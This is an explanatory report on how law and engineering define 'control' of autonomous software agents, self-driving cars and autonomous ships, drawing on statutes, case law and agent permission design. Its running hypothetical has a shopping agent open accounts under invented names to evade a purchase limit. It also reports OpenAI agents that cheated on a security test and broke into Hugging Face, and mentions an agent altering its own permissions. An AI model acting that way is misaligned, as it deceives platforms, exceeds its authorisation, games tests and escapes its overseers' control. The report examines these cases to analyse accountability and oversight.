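# When a Person Counts as Controlling an Autonomous Software Agent

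## What a delegated software agent is and why the law asks who controls it

A software agent is a program that takes a goal from a person and then chooses and carries out the steps itself, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment method. Most agents now on the market run on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Unlike a chatbot that only suggests a flight, an agent can book it. People and businesses use agents to make purchases, send messages, change software and make financial trades. When something goes wrong, a court, a regulator or an insurer often has to decide who controlled the agent. Law and engineering use "control" in several senses, and the answer can be a different person depending on which sense applies.

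### How an agent works

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that combines a language model with other software to call and run external tools. A language model by itself only produces text. In an agent, some of that text is a request to run a named tool with particular inputs, such as a request to open a certain page or edit a certain file. The surrounding software reads the request, runs the tool if its rules permit, and adds the result to the text the model processes next, and the cycle repeats.

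Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the AI company's guide for programmers who build agents on its model Claude, follows one small job through this loop. A programmer asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file of a program. In the first turn, the model requests the command that runs the tests, and three of them fail. In the second, it requests to read the file and the tests. In the third, it requests an edit, then runs the tests again, and all three pass. In the fourth, it requests no tool, so the loop ends and the programmer gets a one-line report. The programmer wrote one sentence and specified none of the steps. A larger job can take dozens of tool calls, and the loop runs until the model stops requesting tools unless somebody sets a limit on turns or spending. A limit of two turns would have stopped this job before the edit.

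Whether a program is an agent depends on how independently it works, which is a matter of degree. To count as an agent in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a program had to work with little human oversight, break a broad objective into smaller ones, change things outside the conversation and handle loosely worded tasks. The practical threshold was low, at three tool calls in a row without step-by-step instructions. The Index also notes that words such as "choose" are shorthand for computation and don't imply that the software has intentions. This report uses such words in the same way.

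People's decisions affect the agent mainly through the software around the model. *Agentao*, a 2026 paper on one such layer of software, states that the model "may propose an action" and that the surrounding program determines whether and how that action runs. With Anthropic's kit, a programmer can list tools that run without approval, list tools that never run, and choose a mode for the rest. Refusing one step is a smaller power than stopping the agent, because the model receives a rejection message and, Anthropic notes, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

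The choice of mode can completely change what a person does. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computations that offers three settings. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes and the user applies them. At "approve", the default, the agent works freely inside the user's project folders but needs approval before it changes anything elsewhere or submits a computation. At "autopilot", it needs no approval. The designers guarded files outside the project because an agent that could edit its own configuration without asking might change its own permissions.

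Commercial products give users less choice than this suggests. Michael and Roesner tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 and found that they tended towards two extremes. Some constantly interrupted the user for approval, while others passed the decision to a second AI model whose workings the user could barely see or adjust. OpenAI's Dots, personal agents launched in September, combine the two approaches. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that the user writes and a separate check before the agent acts.

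The last component is the record of what the agent does. *Agentao* attaches an identifier to every proposed action so that an investigator can match the proposal to the permission decision and the result. Other records are less detailed. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for an agent that operates a web browser, the conversation history keeps screenshots and browsing history until the user deletes them. The compliance log that OpenAI supplies to business customers contains the conversation but not the agent's individual actions, so an investigator would need another source to find out what the agent clicked.

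### Developer, deployer, user and platform

Suppose a hotel company subscribes to ChatGPT agent, and an assistant manager asks it to buy forty kettles from an online shop. Four parties have some influence over what happens.

The developer is the company that trains the model or builds the agent and can change it through updates. Here the developer is OpenAI, which also maintains a list of websites the agent may not visit and builds in the points where it pauses for confirmation. The deployer is the business or person who puts the agent to work, connects it to other systems and sets its permissions. At the hotel company, an administrator handles these tasks. In June 2026, OpenAI said that agent mode stayed off for large organisations until the administrator switched it on, and that the administrator could restrict it to certain staff, choose which apps it could reach and ask OpenAI to block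 particular sites.

The user gives the agent a particular task. Here the user is the assistant manager, who writes the request, answers when the agent pauses, and can interrupt it or take over its browser, for instance to type a password. The platform is the website, exchange or service on which the agent acts, in this case the shop. It can admit or block agents. Steele (2026) reported in November that some retailers now ban them (*OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

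At home, the deployer and the user are usually the same person. A subscriber who uses a Dot to shop connects the apps, sets the task and approves the purchase. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system where the agent never has the card number and every purchase requires a security check. The subscriber reviews the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. Steele adds that the aim is to give the agents more control eventually.

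In business the roles tend to split further. Nearly all of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues catalogued depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, so a company that sells an agent often did not train the model inside it. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the model's provider, the agent software and the tools as separate parties. It assigns responsibility for accepting a proposed action to the agent software, because that software comes after the model in the chain and activates the tools. This rule is sensible for engineers, but it does not yet tell a court which person or company to hold responsible, since software cannot be sued or fined.

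The deployer may also be more than one person. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* explains that agents employees build for their colleagues need human approval by default before they change anything, but that the agent's author can alter this. An administrator who believes a person approves every change may be relying on a setting that someone in another department has relaxed.

### Five legal jobs for one word

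Lawyers use "control" to answer at least five questions: whose act it was, who needs a licence before the activity begins, who owed a duty of care (a duty to take reasonable precautions against harming others), who is guilty of an offence, and who pays. Each question has its own purpose, and a person can have enough control for one and too little for another.

Suppose the shop sells the kettles at a discount, with a limit of ten per customer. While the assistant manager is at lunch, the agent opens three more accounts under invented names and orders ten kettles from each of the four. The shop will want to treat all four orders as the hotel company's, and it has a good case because the company put the agent to work and will receive the kettles. But the assistant manager, whose request led to the orders, may have committed no offence. Fraud offences generally require that a person knew of the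 deception or intended it, and the assistant manager did not know that the extra accounts existed.

A claim of carelessness would be made against someone else, perhaps the administrator who gave junior staff an agent that could open accounts, or a developer that knew its agent worked around purchase limits. Whatever the answers to these questions, the hotel company could have to pay even if it did not control the agent in any sense, because the law sometimes places a loss on the party best able to bear it or insure against it.

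Buying kettles requires no licence, but if the agent had been trading shares for the hotel's guests, a regulator would have wanted to know in advance who was carrying on that business. Licensing differs from the other four questions because a regulator must answer it before anything has happened, so the answer cannot depend on what a particular person was doing at the time of an accident.

### Control as fact, as authority and as responsibility

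The five questions involve three different relations between a person and a machine. Control as a fact is what a person can make happen, which is how engineers use the word. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) quotes a textbook definition in which the object of a control system is to make some output behave in a desired way by manipulating some input. Control as authority is what a person may order. The military definition in the same paper, a commander's authority over part of the activities of other organisations, is of this kind. A commander whose radio has failed still has that authority but cannot use it. Control as responsibility means having to answer for the result.

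At the hotel company, the three can easily belong to different parties. The assistant manager can press the stop button. The finance director has the authority to forbid the purchase but is on a plane. The company is answerable to the shop for the purchase. A witness asked which of them "controlled" the agent could truthfully name any of the three.

Real cases divide in the same way. MyCity, New York City's chatbot for people starting and running businesses, told some of them that they could lawfully take a cut of their workers' tips. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, points out that nobody at City Hall had written code instructing it to give that answer. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center would still hold the city responsible. They sort AI systems by the risk they pose and by whether a person or organisation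 can be held accountable for them, and they class MyCity as a low-risk system with a clear owner. They base their approach on medieval English animal law, under which an owner could be held responsible for a dog's bite without having directed it.

A company can also have full authority over an agent but lose control of it for a time, as OpenAI did in July 2026. Its agents, while cheating on a security test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Everyone knew whose agents they were, so the episode only partly fits Farrar's account of it as one version of a future in which dangerous agents have no identifiable person behind them.

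The facts are harder to establish in Weinstock's own example, in which a person gives an agent a task and the agent divides it among thousands of subagents. By the end, no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. An investigator may still be able to tell who had authority over the whole operation, but may not be able to determine what any person could have prevented, or when.

### Control, oversight and getting what one wants

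AI regulations often call for "human oversight" or "human control" as if the two were the same. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish them by time and by level. Control acts directly on a system's operation, either beforehand or while it runs. This builds on an older definition of control from the study of company boards, "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Oversight reviews what has already happened, or works at the level of policy and governance. A spending limit on the hotel's agent is control, as is an approval prompt that the assistant manager reads and can refuse, while going through the screenshots on Friday is oversight.

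The distinction between control and oversight matters to anyone who could be harmed. Control can prevent a failure, while oversight finds it, repairs it or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. Oversight can prevent a failure only if it has some control to act through. Manheim and Homewood note that banks do both, catching some frauds while the payment is under way and reversing others afterwards. Reversal is a good remedy for a payment but a poor one for an email that has already reached a journalist. They also treat accountability as separate from both, since good oversight can help establish who should answer for a failure but does not settle it.

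The distinction between control and oversight can depend on where one system ends and another begins. If a production line and the inspector who rejects its faulty goods are two systems, the inspector oversees the line. If they are one system, the inspector is part of its control. Manheim and Homewood accept that management may describe the arrangement either way, and they have a further category, active oversight, for people who watch a system in real time and step in. A court therefore learns little from what a job is called. The useful part of the distinction for a court is timing, meaning whether the person could still change the outcome when they learned what the agent was doing.

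Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" whose achievement is not already certain, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that somebody desires. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes without any action, or a fair lottery, because winning is not reliable.

Four conditions follow from the definition. The person or group must be able to set goals and change them. The means they use must work as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Those means must have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The goals of the parts must agree well enough with the goals of the whole. Control is therefore always relative to a particular person or group and a particular level of goal. The hotel company might lose all control of the agent but still control how its rooms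 are equipped, because it can buy kettles elsewhere.

The two views of control lead to different conclusions about the same facts. An assistant manager who can stop the agent at any moment has the power to terminate action that Manheim and Homewood describe, even if the agent never buys the right kettles and so fails to meet the goal. In the case of the invented accounts, the agent meets the goal by buying the kettles, but the assistant manager is at lunch and can do nothing about the step that matters. Chin and colleagues address this by noting that goals can be vague or unspoken, and the assistant manager presumably also wanted to buy the kettles honestly. But a court would then have to reconstruct what the person wanted before deciding whether they were in control, and people tend to describe their intentions more favorably after an accident.

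Reliability raises a second difficulty. The goal-based definition by design leaves the standard of reliability to the context and to whoever sets the goal, and a single run cannot establish reliability. The definition suits its original purpose of explaining how people and institutions lose control of things they care about. But most legal disputes concern one act on one day, and for those a definition based on what a person could start, limit or stop is easier to apply.

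### Testable and nominal definitions

A definition of control is testable if some observation would show that a person did not have it. For example, an examiner can test whether a person is able to halt the agent before it pays by starting a purchase, trying to stop it and seeing whether the money leaves. A definition is nominal if a title, a signature or a rule satisfies it, whatever the person could actually do. If the controller is whoever the company's register names, nothing about the agent's behaviour could show that the register was wrong. A good test must also meet further criteria. Outsiders often have little to observe. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their catalogue. Five definitions compete in law and practice. Physical input places control with the person whose movements or commands produce each action. Supervision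 places it with the person who watches the system and must step in if it goes wrong. Manheim and Homewood use "supervision" more broadly, to cover control and oversight together. A veto places control with the person who can refuse an action beforehand or halt it once it has begun. Configuration places it with the person who sets in advance the goals, limits and permissions within which the system acts. Legal authority rests on a right to give the orders or on designation, the naming of a person or company as responsible. Of the five, it is the easiest to satisfy with paperwork alone.

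## Control as physical input: who drives an automated car

The narrowest definition of control is physical. A person controls a machine only while their movements or commands produce its movements, as when a driver turns the wheel and the car turns. A camera or data recorder can show whether the person gave any input. This definition suited road law for a century because cars could not travel far without someone steering. Now they can, and legislators and courts have had to decide whether anyone controls a car that nobody is steering.

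### Motion and monitoring in British law

Section 1 of the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines "control" of a vehicle physically, as control of its motion. Under the same section, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment, rather than an individual, is controlling it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle".

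Limiting control to motion excludes much of what people ordinarily call control. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) describe steering, accelerating and braking as the means of controlling a car. A passenger who tells a car to drive to Leeds chooses its destination but does not control its motion. Someone steering the car remotely from an office does control its motion, since section 1 of the Act does not require the individual to be inside.

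Many cars on sale can hold their lane and speed while the driver's hands are off the wheel. No individual controls the car's motion at those moments, so a test based only on motion would count the car as self-driving. Under the monitoring condition, the car is not autonomous, because the driver still has to watch the road. The law firm Slaughter and May concludes that "hands off, eyes on" steering should fail the Act's self-driving test for this reason.

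Section 1 describes what people are doing, but the Department for Transport reads it as describing what they have to do. On that reading, a car that needs somebody to monitor it does not travel autonomously. If the driver of such a car falls asleep, the equipment controls the motion and nobody is monitoring, so the car is travelling autonomously on the section's literal wording but not on the Department's reading. The driver remains legally responsible either way, because responsibility shifts only if the government has authorised the car, and it may authorise only a car that can travel autonomously "safely and legally".

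### The user-in-charge

Some authorised cars will have a feature that drives them for only part of a journey, such as the motorway stretch, and will need a person to drive the rest. Under section 46, an individual is the "user-in-charge" if the car has an authorised feature of this kind, the feature is on, and the individual is in the car and in position to control it "but is not controlling it".

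Under section 47, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. If the car runs a red light, any penalty falls on the authorised self-driving entity, the company legally responsible for how the car drives. For other purposes, section 49 treats the user-in-charge as the driver, even though the Act defines this person as someone who is not controlling the car. The user-in-charge must hold a licence, stay awake and off the phone, insure the car, secure the load, see that children wear seat belts and pay the tolls.

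A person who climbs into the back seat keeps those duties until someone else takes over the role or the feature is switched off. Section 53 also makes it an offence to use a vehicle on the road while nobody is controlling it or in a position to do so, unless an authorised driverless feature is on and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment if somebody dies.

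The car hands over control by issuing a "transition demand", which section 7 defines as a demand that the user-in-charge take control by the end of a set period. Regulations must ensure that anyone who might lawfully be in charge, including people with disabilities, can perceive the demand, and that the period is long enough to prepare and take over. The car must keep driving safely and legally until then, give another signal when the time runs out, and handle the situation safely if nobody responds.

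The Act does not say how long the period lasts. Suppose it is ten seconds. If the car crosses a solid white line six seconds after the demand, the user-in-charge is immune. If it does so after twelve seconds and nobody has taken over, the user-in-charge is liable as a driver, unless the car breached the requirement to deal safely with nobody taking over. If the user-in-charge takes the wheel after five seconds and hits a kerb a second later because the car had already swung towards it, the immunity still applies, provided that a careful and competent driver could have done no better. Milligan (2024) welcomes this arrangement in *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024* because it avoids a "halfway house" in which people must scrutinise a car that is supposed to be driving itself.

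A defendant who claims the immunity in a criminal trial must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and, in most cases, that the transition period had not expired. Each authorisation must specify how the feature is turned on and off, and that specification determines whether it was on. A court would probably give more weight to the car's record of mode changes than to anyone's memory.

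Very little of this applies yet. The official text of the Act, current to 12 June 2026, marks the definition of control, the user-in-charge provisions, the transition demand and the new offence as not in force. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* records that the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered driving software since 1 January 2026. Most of Part 5, which covers permits for driverless passenger services, came into force on 15 May, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The government cannot authorise any car under the Act until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and consultation on the draft ran until 9 September. The encyclopaedia entry *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives late 2027 as the revised date for full operation.

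### Where assistance ends

Engineers draw a similar line on a scale from 0 to 5 published by SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. The legally important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the car steers and manages its speed, but a human must constantly watch the road and correct mistakes. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but the human must take over when the system signals. At Levels 4 and 5, no human needs to be ready to take over.

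Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, as sold to private owners, are Level 2 systems. A car may steer itself across a city and still be at Level 2, because the level depends on how the manufacturer designed the work to be divided between car and driver, not on how well the car drives. The level is therefore partly a label that the manufacturer chooses. A manufacturer that wants its customers to remain responsible can design the feature as Level 2 and tell them to keep watching. The British Act reduces this freedom because the government decides whether a car passes the self-driving test.

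Product names have blurred the boundary further. In November 2026, Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe (Salisbury, 2026, *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*). From 7 January 2027, British rules will reserve words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" in consumer marketing for vehicles that the government has listed or authorised as able to drive themselves.

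### American statutes that name an operator

Several American states avoid the question of who is moving the car by defining the operator in advance. Florida has used two definitions. The Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation* (2017) contains the older one, which made the operator the person who caused the technology to engage, whether or not that person was in the car. Pressing a button once could therefore make someone the operator for the whole trip. This definition still involved some physical input, since an investigator could look for the person who pressed the button.

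Florida amended the section in 2019. The present version, the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024), makes the driving system the operator while it is engaged. The rule applies for the purposes of the state's traffic chapter, "unless the context otherwise requires".

Texas law first treated the owner of the driving system as the operator, though "solely for the purpose of assessing compliance" with traffic and motor vehicle laws, and treated the system as licensed (LegalFix, *Operator of Automated Motor Vehicle*, 2019). The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* changed this in 2025, and the current section makes the driving system the operator when it is engaged (Counsel Stack, *Vehicle Operators*, 2026). The bill also tied the definition of a driving system to Levels 3, 4 and 5, and removed an older phrase about driving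 "without any intervention or supervision by a human operator", which would have fitted Level 3 badly.

A police officer can apply these rules by checking the car's data to see whether the system was on, without finding out what anyone's hands were doing. But when the system is the operator, the people in the car mostly don't count as its driver, so another rule has to identify who pays. *Texas House Bill HB5117* (Hopper, 2025), proposed in March 2025, would treat the system's manufacturer as the operator, but only for deciding liability after a collision. The matter is open in Florida, where Smatko (2026), in *Personal Injury Claims Involving Autonomous Vehicles in Florida*, found no reported decision on an injury claim involving a fully autonomous vehicle.

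California's Vehicle Code has an older definition similar to Florida's first one. It defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who causes the technology to engage. In a driverless taxi, that person might be a company employee or conceivably the passenger who taps "start". The definition was little help to police in San Bruno in September 2025, when they stopped an empty Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn and had nobody to ticket.

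Since 1 July 2026, a state law, Assembly Bill 1777, has allowed California officers to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to an autonomous car's manufacturer. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the permits for driverless cars. The officer needs to establish what the car did and that its driving system was on, but nobody has to decide who was controlling it.

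### Control without movement

Drink-driving law in the United States extends "control" to people whose cars are standing still. Many states make it an offence to drive, or to be in "actual physical control" of a vehicle, while drunk, so that the police can step in before a drunk person sets off.

The Minnesota Supreme Court applied this idea broadly in *State v. Fleck* (2010). Police found Fleck drunk and asleep in the driver's seat of a car in its usual parking space, with the keys in the console between the seats. When officers later tried the key, the car would not start. The court still upheld his conviction. In Minnesota, a person is in physical control of a vehicle if they have the means to set it moving and are close to its controls.

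Maryland's highest court was more lenient in *Atkinson v. State* (1993). Atkinson was asleep in the driver's seat of a legally parked car, with the key in the ignition and the engine off. The court overturned the conviction, reasoning that the law should not punish a person who is only using a car as shelter. It gave judges six factors to weigh:

- whether the engine is running or the ignition is on
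- where in the vehicle the person is, and in what position
- whether the person is awake or asleep
- where the key is
- whether the headlights are on
- whether the car is in the roadway or legally parked

A police officer can see most of these through the car window, so the doctrine is fairly easy to test. They are evidence of what the person could do next or had recently done. The name "actual physical control" is therefore misleading, because courts look for the ability to start the car and some risk that the person will. This standard is closer to the British phrase "in position to exercise control" than to control of the car's motion.

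Under this approach, a drunk owner in the driver's seat of a car that is driving itself could be convicted in many states, since the wheel and pedals are within reach. A drunk passenger in the back of a driverless taxi would have a much better argument against conviction. *Fleck* also shows that a test that sounds factual can depart from the facts. The sleeping defendant was convicted even though the car's failure to start was good evidence that the defendant could not have moved it.

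### Drivers who let the car drive

Drivers blamed automatic devices in court long before Tesla existed. In *State v. Packin* (1969), a New Jersey motorist charged with speeding blamed the cruise control. The appeals court held that a person who entrusts the car to an automatic device is still driving it. A Kansas court agreed in *State v. Baker* (1977), where the driver had chosen to switch on the cruise control, which then stuck and carried the car to 77 mph in a 55 mph zone. In both cases the driver's foot was off the accelerator, so defining control strictly as physical input would have given the driver a better defence than the courts allowed.

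In Britain, Bhavesh Patel switched on Autopilot on the M1 motorway in 2017 and moved to the passenger seat, leaving nobody within reach of the pedals. He pleaded guilty to dangerous driving and received an 18-month driving ban.

*People v. Riad* is the leading American prosecution. In December 2019, Kevin George Aziz Riad's Tesla Model S left a freeway near Los Angeles with Autopilot on, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation* reports that the case is believed to be the first American felony prosecution of a driver using a system like Autopilot. Fortune (2022) reported that the federal road safety regulator, when asked about the charges, said no car on sale could drive itself.

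According to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*, a Tesla engineer testified at the preliminary hearing that no brakes were applied and that the car's sensors indicated Riad had a hand on the steering wheel. A judge found enough evidence for a trial, but Riad pleaded no contest. Carrier Management (2023) reported that the judge imposed probation, though the maximum sentence was more than seven years in prison.

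The brake data fit poorly with the physical definition. If control means producing the car's movements, the lack of braking is evidence that Riad was not controlling its speed, and should have helped the defence. It helped the prosecution instead, because prosecutors treated Riad as a driver who ought to have braked. That argument depends on a duty to watch and intervene, which the physical definition does not include. Because Riad pleaded no contest, the case produced no appeal ruling on whether a person using Autopilot is driving, so it is weak evidence of what the law is, though it is good evidence of how prosecutors see such drivers.

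Tesla has similarly argued in civil cases that a driver's lack of input shows a failure to control the car. Justine Hsu sued the company after a Model S on Autopilot veered off course on a Los Angeles street. According to Fortune (2023), Tesla replied that the manual told drivers to stay in control at all times, and that Hsu had no hands on the wheel and failed to correct the car. The jury found for Tesla. In *Benavides v. Tesla* in 2025, however, a Florida jury put part of the fault on the company.

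Drivers who fall asleep are the hardest test of defining control as physical input. In October 2026, a Tesla drove past flares and cones on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* reported that the 22-year-old behind the wheel told the Highway Patrol they had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Investigators said the driver was sober. *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reported dozens of such dangerous incidents in the United States and Canada. A sleeping person gives the car no commands and does not watch it. If the law defined control only as physical input, a sleeping driver would have a better defence than one who was awake and braked too late.

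### Typing, clicking and timers

People send a software agent physical inputs by typing, clicking and speaking rather than by turning a steering wheel, and the definition can be applied to each of these inputs. In the hotel example, the assistant manager typed a request for forty kettles, and the agent opened the invented accounts on its own.

Whether a person who types a command controls the result depends on how much the command specifies. "Click the Buy button on this page" leaves the software almost nothing to choose, and the person who types it controls the purchase much as a driver with power steering controls the wheels. "Buy forty kettles" leaves open the shop, the number of orders and the accounts. The assistant manager's typing started the events that led to the invented accounts, but the request did not specify those accounts.

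A lawyer for the shop could argue that a general command is still a command, as the courts held for cruise control. But cruise control does one thing, which the driver has chosen, while an agent may do thousands of things that nobody has listed. If starting the agent counts as controlling everything it does afterwards, the definition becomes Florida's 2017 rule, under which whoever presses the button is the operator. That may be a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but the definition would no longer describe who produced a particular action, because nothing that happened after the first click could change the answer.

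Physical control is clearest when a person takes over the agent's browser. While the assistant manager types a password or a delivery address, each action on the page follows from a movement of the hand. Control returns to the software when the person lets go, much as it returns to a car when the driver, after taking the wheel, switches the automated driving feature back on. A record of the two moments would divide the session cleanly between the person and the software. Clicking "approve" falls somewhere in between, because the person physically produces the payment but the agent has chosen what it is for.

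Under the physical definition, nobody controls an agent while it runs on a timer. Suppose the hotel company schedules its agent to check supplies at three every Monday morning and reorder whatever is low. On the night it orders four hundred kettles, nobody has typed or clicked anything, and the employee who set the schedule may have left the company a year earlier. On British roads, section 53 would make the equivalent journey an offence unless a licensed operator was overseeing it.

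### What input logs can prove

The great advantage of the physical definition is that records can disprove a claim of control in a given case, and few other definitions give investigators so definite a test. If the hotel's log places the assistant manager's last message at 12:58 and the first invented account at 13:36, with no human input in between, the assistant manager did not physically open the account. If the log instead shows that someone took over the browser at 13:35, a person appears to have opened the account.

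The records must exist and must distinguish the person's actions from the agent's. An agent that works through the user's own browser and account may send a shop the same clicks as a person would, so the shop's records alone may not show which of them acted. A log kept by the agent's own software can distinguish them better, but OpenAI's compliance log for its browser agent leaves out individual actions. When OpenAI launched that agent in 2025, it said that it did not store what users typed while they had taken over the browser. This sensibly protects passwords, but it may leave the least detailed record of the periods when a human was most clearly in control.

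Even a complete log identifies only an account or a device, and colleagues share passwords. Gaps in the log also don't show what a person was doing. An attentive driver who sees no need to act produces the same record as one who is asleep, at least until something goes wrong. The sensors in Riad's car registered a hand on the wheel, but that didn't prove he was paying attention. Likewise, an assistant manager who read every step on the screen would leave the same gaps between messages as one who was at lunch.

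For most of what an agent does, an accurate log will contain no human input, because people use agents to avoid giving it. Such a log helps an assistant manager accused of opening the invented accounts in person, but the shop has four orders to fill or cancel and can't use the log to work out whose they are.

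## Control as supervision: ships on autopilot

Under the supervisory definition, a person controls a system if they watch it while it acts, have a duty to step in when it goes wrong, and have the means to do so. An input log cannot show whether the person was watching. A taxi passenger who watches the road does not control the taxi, because they have no duty to brake. A night manager who must answer for an agent but has no access to its screen lacks the means to step in, and so does not control it either. Someone who has both the duty and the means but does not watch is present but not in control.

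Shipping has the longest record of control through supervision. Autopilots have steered merchant ships since the 1920s, and the law has required an officer on watch throughout.

### Why the autopilot never replaced the officer

A basic autopilot holds a heading by comparing the compass reading with the course the officer has set and moving the rudder to remove the difference. More advanced versions follow a planned route using satellite positions, but neither kind detects other ships.

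Rule 5 of the international collision regulations (COLREG) requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing" and by all other suitable means, to fully appraise the situation and the risk of collision. The duty does not depend on who or what is steering. An officer who switches on the autopilot no longer steers but must still keep as careful a lookout as before.

Under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, a crew using autopilot in heavy traffic, poor visibility or other hazardous situations must be able to return to manual steering immediately, and the officer must be able to call on a qualified helmsman without delay. A responsible officer must make or supervise the change, and the crew must test the manual steering after long use of the autopilot.

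An inspector can test the steering rule in a minute by asking the officer to switch to manual steering. The lookout rule is harder to test, because a person can face the window and notice nothing. SOLAS partly addresses this by requiring a bridge watch alarm, which the officer must reset at an interval of 3 to 12 minutes. If nobody does, a light flashes, an alarm sounds on the bridge, and further alarms then summon another officer or the master (captain). The device can detect that an officer is asleep or absent, but not that an officer is distracted and pressing the button out of habit.

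The watch alarm also has to be on. When the prawn trawler Crystal Stream hit an underwater obstruction in a Scottish loch in June 2025, the skipper was keeping watch alone. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that the watch alarm was not connected to the autopilot and was not operating, according to IIMS's *Dangers of lone watchkeeping and fatigue highlighted after loss of prawn trawler* (2026).

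### A master who may be ashore

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has extended this model to ships that can navigate themselves. Its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) took effect on 1 July. The Code applies to cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, where the country that registers the ship considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. It is voluntary, so its provisions use the word "should". Few ships of this kind exist. Kasimatis notes in *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea* that one of them, the Norwegian container ship Yara Birkeland, has operated under human supervision since 2022.

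The Code defines control broadly, as "purposeful action on or in a process, to meet specified objectives". A control action can consist of acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or carrying one out. An officer who studies the radar and decides to hold the course has therefore performed several control actions without touching anything. An "agent" in the Code may be a human or a computer system, so software can also perform and supervise control actions.

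The master, however, must be human. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at a time. The master may work from a remote operations centre on land, but if there are people on board, the master should be there too. When command passes to or between centres, the incoming master should have enough time to understand the situation before taking responsibility. Two places should never be able to control the ship at once, and both the ship and the centre should display which of them has control.

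Under the Code, the people in charge should also be able to understand the system's outputs, check its decisions where appropriate, and intervene or override it if required. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to become aware of the situation and take over. The override for the navigation system should be simple, immediate and independent of that system. Independence matters because a stop command that passes through faulty software may fail for the same reason as the software.

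Finally, the ship's systems should keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to restore a complete record of operations, including automated decisions where applicable. Thirty days is long enough for a collision, which people notice at once. It would be less suitable for the hotel company's agent, because somebody might discover its invented accounts only when querying an invoice two months later.

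### The capability gap

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, finds a contradiction in an advanced draft of the Code, which defines autonomy by the absence of human intervention but also requires human oversight. Friedman therefore doubts that any function could be completely autonomous in practice, and also finds it unclear whether the centre on land could itself run without people. The Code partly acknowledges the tension, stating that running a ship without any human interaction "has limitations" and calling for crew and remote operators always to be able and prepared to take over.

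The adopted wording makes it possible to avoid the contradiction. Equipment is autonomous if its makers have designed and verified it to determine control actions without human intervention "under specified conditions". This definition describes what the equipment can do without help, so equipment can meet it while a person stands ready to interrupt, as a driving instructor with a second brake pedal does with a competent pupil. Friedman's doubt still matters in practice, because if somebody must be prepared to take over at every moment, the owner has not freed that person for other work.

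da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, does not discuss Friedman's objection but offers a different account of where the danger lies. Much writing on autonomous machines fears a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can be held responsible. The Code avoids that by always naming a master. The more precise risk, da Luz argues, is a "capability gap": an organisation can give a person responsibility without the information, time, authority and means of intervention that the job requires.

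Suppose a master ashore has an accurate radar picture and a working override, but the satellite link delays both by 40 seconds. In a crowded strait, the master learns of each danger too late to avoid it.

To find such a gap, da Luz would check whether the master receives understandable information, has time to use it, stands in a clear line of authority, and leaves records that let others reconstruct what happened. This is a reading of the Code, not a test for legal liability, which the Code does not settle. It still helps define control, because it identifies observations that would show a properly appointed supervisor was not in control.

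Nobody has yet tried the Code out systematically. The IMO plans a trial period, the "experience-building phase", before it makes the Code binding. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), the committee agreed in May to hold the trial, but its working group ran out of time to discuss the framework and left it for the December session. That session had not begun as of 5 December, according to the dates in IMO's invitation, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)* (2026).

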